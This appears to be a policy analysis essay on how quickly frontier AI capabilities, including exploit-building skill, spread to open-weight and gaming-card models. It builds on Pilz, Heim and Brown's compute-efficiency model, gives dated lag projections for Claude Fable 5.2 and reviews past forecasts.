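It seems natural to expect falling costs to erase the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they may not. In their model, performance p depends on the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

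p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. In one example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, including for the biggest spenders. Suppose a dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the biggest spender reaches that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender has newer abilities that nobody else has.

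Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. By a rough calculation, the mid-sized company, with a tenth of the leader's compute, would need about 15 months to catch up. Based on Epoch's guess about distillation, the company might perform as if it had 30% to 50% of the leader's compute, which would cut the wait to about five to eight months. That is close to the measured lag of open-weight models, but both inputs are uncertain and the agreement may be partly luck.

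The lag between leading and trailing developers grows if the leaders increase their compute spending faster than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a trailing developer's compute only doubled each year while the leader's quadrupled, its lag would grow by nearly five months every year. The average lag hasn't grown that quickly, so trailing developers have probably increased their compute about as fast as the leaders or become better at copying them.

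Pilz and colleagues also describe a ceiling effect. Once the best models complete a task almost every time, further gains barely help the leader, and smaller developers catch up. The leader keeps its advantage on harder tasks, where there is still room for improvement.

The basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. That assumption no longer holds when a developer publishes a model's weights, because individuals then get its abilities as soon as it is released. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this and call such a release irreversible. Some dangerous abilities may also need little compute. According to Pilz and colleagues, the protein-structure model AlphaFold used about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so specialized biology tools could spread without help from the largest developers.

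### A dated projection for Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2 is 31 points ahead of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Raschka's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra already shares the lead on Epoch's index, so the first stage is over. The dates below count from 17 November 2026, when Epoch published its tests of Claude Fable 5.2. They may be slightly late because Anthropic had released the model by then.

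For a downloadable model, the short lag is four months, which is Epoch's average, and the long lag is eight months, which CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a model that runs on a gaming card, the short lag is 12 months and the long lag is the two years implied by Osman's forecast. The 12 months is the slow end of Epoch's 2025 range, used here because the 2026 evidence suggests that small models are further behind.

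In the last two rows, each lag is multiplied by 1.75, on the assumption that the ability to do long tasks spreads more slowly. That factor is roughly the ratio of GLM-5.2's lag on AISI's long cyber tests to its lag on the short ones.

| What spreads | Short lag | Long lag |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance, downloadable model | 4 months: March 2027 | 8 months: July 2027 |
| Average performance, one gaming card | 12 months: November 2027 | 24 months: November 2028 |
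| Long tasks, downloadable model | 7 months: June 2027 | 14 months: January 2028 |
| Long tasks, one gaming card | 21 months: August 2028 | 42 months: May 2030 |

If the ability to do long tasks does spread more slowly, a downloadable model could match Fable 5.2's average score in March 2027 and still be three months behind it on long tasks. At the frontier's recent doubling time, that model could do 22-hour tasks, while Fable 5.2 can do 40-hour ones.

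The factor of 1.75 comes from one model and could easily be wrong. The 14-month figure is probably too long, because CAISI's eight-month figure already reflects some long tests. It is also unclear whether long tasks multiply the lag or add a fixed delay. If they add three months at every stage, the dates for a gaming card become February 2028 and February 2029, 6 and 15 months earlier than in the table.

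### What could break the projection

A sudden jump at the frontier can take longer to copy than ordinary progress. Raschka describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as on par with Claude Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September. If Fable 5.1 scored close to Kimi's 337, the frontier gained about 31 points in the 11 weeks after that release, compared with at most about 14 in the 12 weeks before it. An open-weight developer that took four months to match a small gain might need longer to match this one.

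Past jumps have spread at very different speeds. A second closed developer needed almost a year to match GPT-4, but under four months to match o1. This may be because o1 depended on a training method that others could reproduce once they knew it worked, while GPT-4 depended more on scale. Mythos Preview's jump in exploit building took about five months to reach a downloadable model, according to Anthropic's test.

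When companies keep models unreleased, the forecast's starting date is too late, because the period in which only one company has the ability begins before outsiders know about it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want the largest developers to share information about what their models can do.

Second, withholding models can make the gap appear to shrink. If the leading companies kept everything after Fable 5.2 private, a downloadable model could pass the best public model even while the private models were further ahead than before. Withholding a model may also slow the spread of its capabilities by protecting it from distillation, even if the company publishes the model's results, as OpenAI did with its unreleased mathematics model.

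Open-weight developers can also stop publishing weights. Alibaba had released weights for other Qwen3 models, but Epoch's table lists Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's service. Mozilla's September ranking separately labels models whose developers had promised weights but not yet published them. Losing the Chinese developers would have the largest effect, because the best model from American open-weight developers is further behind. If only the American developers kept publishing, the projected dates for a downloadable model would move back by almost three months.

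The opposite could also happen. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, and that Washington debated banning open models but decided against it.

### Who makes forecasts, and how they have done

Organizations such as Epoch AI and AISI mostly measure the current lag. Forecasts with specific dates tend to come from individuals and companies, some of which have a stake in open or local models. The blogger solresol, who admits to a poor forecasting record, published the most detailed one in July 2026. It gives separate lags for open weights, gaming cards and office computers.

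| Forecaster | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin, founder of an AI company, June 2026 | trend line puts the lag at zero on 3 December 2026, though Dborin doubted it | 93 days on that date |
| Lambert, who has worked on open models, February 2026 | open models most likely stay six to nine months behind | about four months on public tests, eight to ten on private ones |
| solresol, July 2026 | open-weight models capable of cyberwarfare between April and August 2027 | GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, built exploits almost as often as Mythos |
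| Osman, 2026 | one gaming card runs a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months | due around the end of 2027 |

Dborin's trend line was too fast, and solresol's forecast was too slow by at least seven months if GLM-5.3's exploit building counts as cyberwarfare. Solresol's forecast was wrong because it treated Mythos as a specialized system that ordinary frontier models would match only at the end of 2026, with open-weight models following four to eight months later. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly on cyber tasks instead of waiting for ordinary frontier models to match Mythos.

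In the same forecast, solresol expects a Mythos-class model to run on a gaming card in 2028 or 2029, allowing 10 to 20 months after open weights. Counting from GLM-5.3's actual release instead gives June 2027 to April 2028. That would leave less time to replace old routers and other connected devices, which solresol expects to be among the easiest targets. The earlier range applies only to exploit building, the skill at which GLM-5.3 came closest to Mythos, and assumes that someone can fit that skill into a model small enough for the card.
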